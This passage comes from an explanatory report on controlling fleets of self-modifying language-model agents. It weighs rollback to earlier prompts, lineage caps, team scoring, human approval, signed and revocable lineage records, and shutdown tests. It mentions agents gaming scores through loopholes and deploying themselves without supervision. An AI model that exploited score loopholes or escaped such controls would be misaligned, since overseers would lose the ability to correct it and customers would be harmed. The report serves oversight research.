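Cagan and colleagues conclude that returning to an earlier prompt is safer than intervening. The selector chose the round 1 prompt every time, so it avoided the decline by discarding all the later rewriting. For brain fog, the round 2 prompt would have scored 0.44, but it didn't stand out as the best on the first set of notes.

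The evidence against the guiding agent is weaker than the paper suggests. The agent matched the selector on shortness of breath and did better than the last unguided version on chest pain. It failed badly only on brain fog, where about six of the 200 notes (3 per cent) were positive, so each missed case would lower the share of cases found by about 17 percentage points. In two of the unguided rounds, the brain-fog prompts found no cases but were still 95 to 97 per cent accurate, because nearly all the notes were negative.

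When a new prompt did worse than the previous one on the first set of notes, the Pythia program returned to the previous one and tried again. Results still swung widely, so a company should keep every earlier version, not only the latest. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) advises developers to let such a process run and then pick the best outcome. That is reasonable for stored notes, but in a live service bad versions would answer customers while the process ran.

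To restore an old agent exactly, a company must have stored its prompt, memory, tools and settings, and still have access to the same language model. It should also test the old version against the current one on new tickets, since customers and products may have changed. One way is to keep the old version permanently running on a small share of tickets. Restoring the old version would stop further harm, but it wouldn't correct refunds that later versions had wrongly paid or refused.

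### Limiting how far a winner spreads

Other safeguards control which groups compete and how much of the fleet one winner can take over. Scoring teams instead of individuals removes the advantage of harming teammates, as it did for Muir's caged hens. But a department of 20 agents in teams of five has only four scores to compare each month, which provide less information than 20 individual scores would. One lucky team could also supply a quarter or more of the next generation. No experiment described here tests team selection on language-model agents.

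A company can also cap the number of agents from any one lineage. In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, one lineage usually took over, so almost every agent ended up with its faults. With a cap of five agents per lineage, a fault in one lineage would affect at most a quarter of the customer-service department. If the best lineage closes 10 per cent more tickets than the others, the cap also reduces the department's gain from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The cap offers little protection if several lineages independently find a loophole that the score rewards.

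Brennan and colleagues show that varied behaviour protects against events that affect all agents at once, though their model also allows fixed prohibitions for actions that no agent should take. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of earlier agents improved its final score, but the researchers didn't test whether the archive made the agents safer.

A comparison group whose agents are replaced at random, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, would show the company whether selection caused a change in quality. Detecting a fall in the share of problems solved from 80 to 70 per cent would take about 290 audited tickets from each group. The company would need more than that in practice, because tickets handled by the same agent tend to have similar results and a small group can drift by chance. The comparison only detects harm, so the company still has to decide in advance what result would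 make it stop.

Human approval lets someone notice a bad change, but nobody has measured how many harmful edits approvers catch in the commercial products that require it. Wahi describes a system in which automatic checks can reject a prompt edit that a language-model reviewer has approved, and tests after the edit can reveal damage the reviewer missed. A human reader could miss the same things, so approval works best alongside those checks.

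In a short letter with no data, Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings, and that variants be signed and revocable. A signature would let the developer's software reject any configuration that nobody had approved, and revocation would withdraw that approval. With lineage records, a developer could revoke every descendant of a bad edit at once. Their other conditions for release include a ban on agents deploying themselves without supervision, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests that developers specify beforehand.

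At the customer-service company, a useful record would give each agent's parent and scores, the exact edit and the reason for it, who approved it, and any earlier rejections. In December, the company could use the record to find every agent descended from the one that in March lost its instruction to check fixes, but it would still need an audit to discover that the missing instruction mattered.

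### How strong the evidence is

| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested on agents** | | |
| Randomly replaced comparison group | Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market | Reveals harm but doesn't prevent it |
| Restoring the best earlier version | Cagan and colleagues' clinical prompts | Few cases, and it always chose round 1 |
| Archive of varied lineages | Zhang and colleagues' coding agents | Improved scores, with no test of safety |
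| **Tested elsewhere** | | |
| Weaker selection and tuned stopping | Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues, on single answers | Needs some measure of true quality |
| Scoring teams | Hens and quail | Fewer groups to compare |
| **Only argued for** | | |
| Longer trials before retirement | Calculation | Slower, and no help against a stable loophole |
| Using a misalignment test only to reject | MacDermott's calculation | Repeated edits remove the benefit |
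| Caps on each lineage | Calculation | Slows the spread of good agents too |
| Human approval | Common in products, with no measured catch rate | Reviewers can miss plausible changes |
| Lineage records and revocation | Rana and Singh's letter | Someone must first find the fault |

Lineage records rank low because nobody has tested them, but they cost little to keep, and several stronger measures depend on them, such as restoring an agent's ancestor or capping a lineage. Permanently weaker selection is harder to justify without audits, because it delays real improvements as well as unwanted changes, and the company can't tell the two apart from the score alone.
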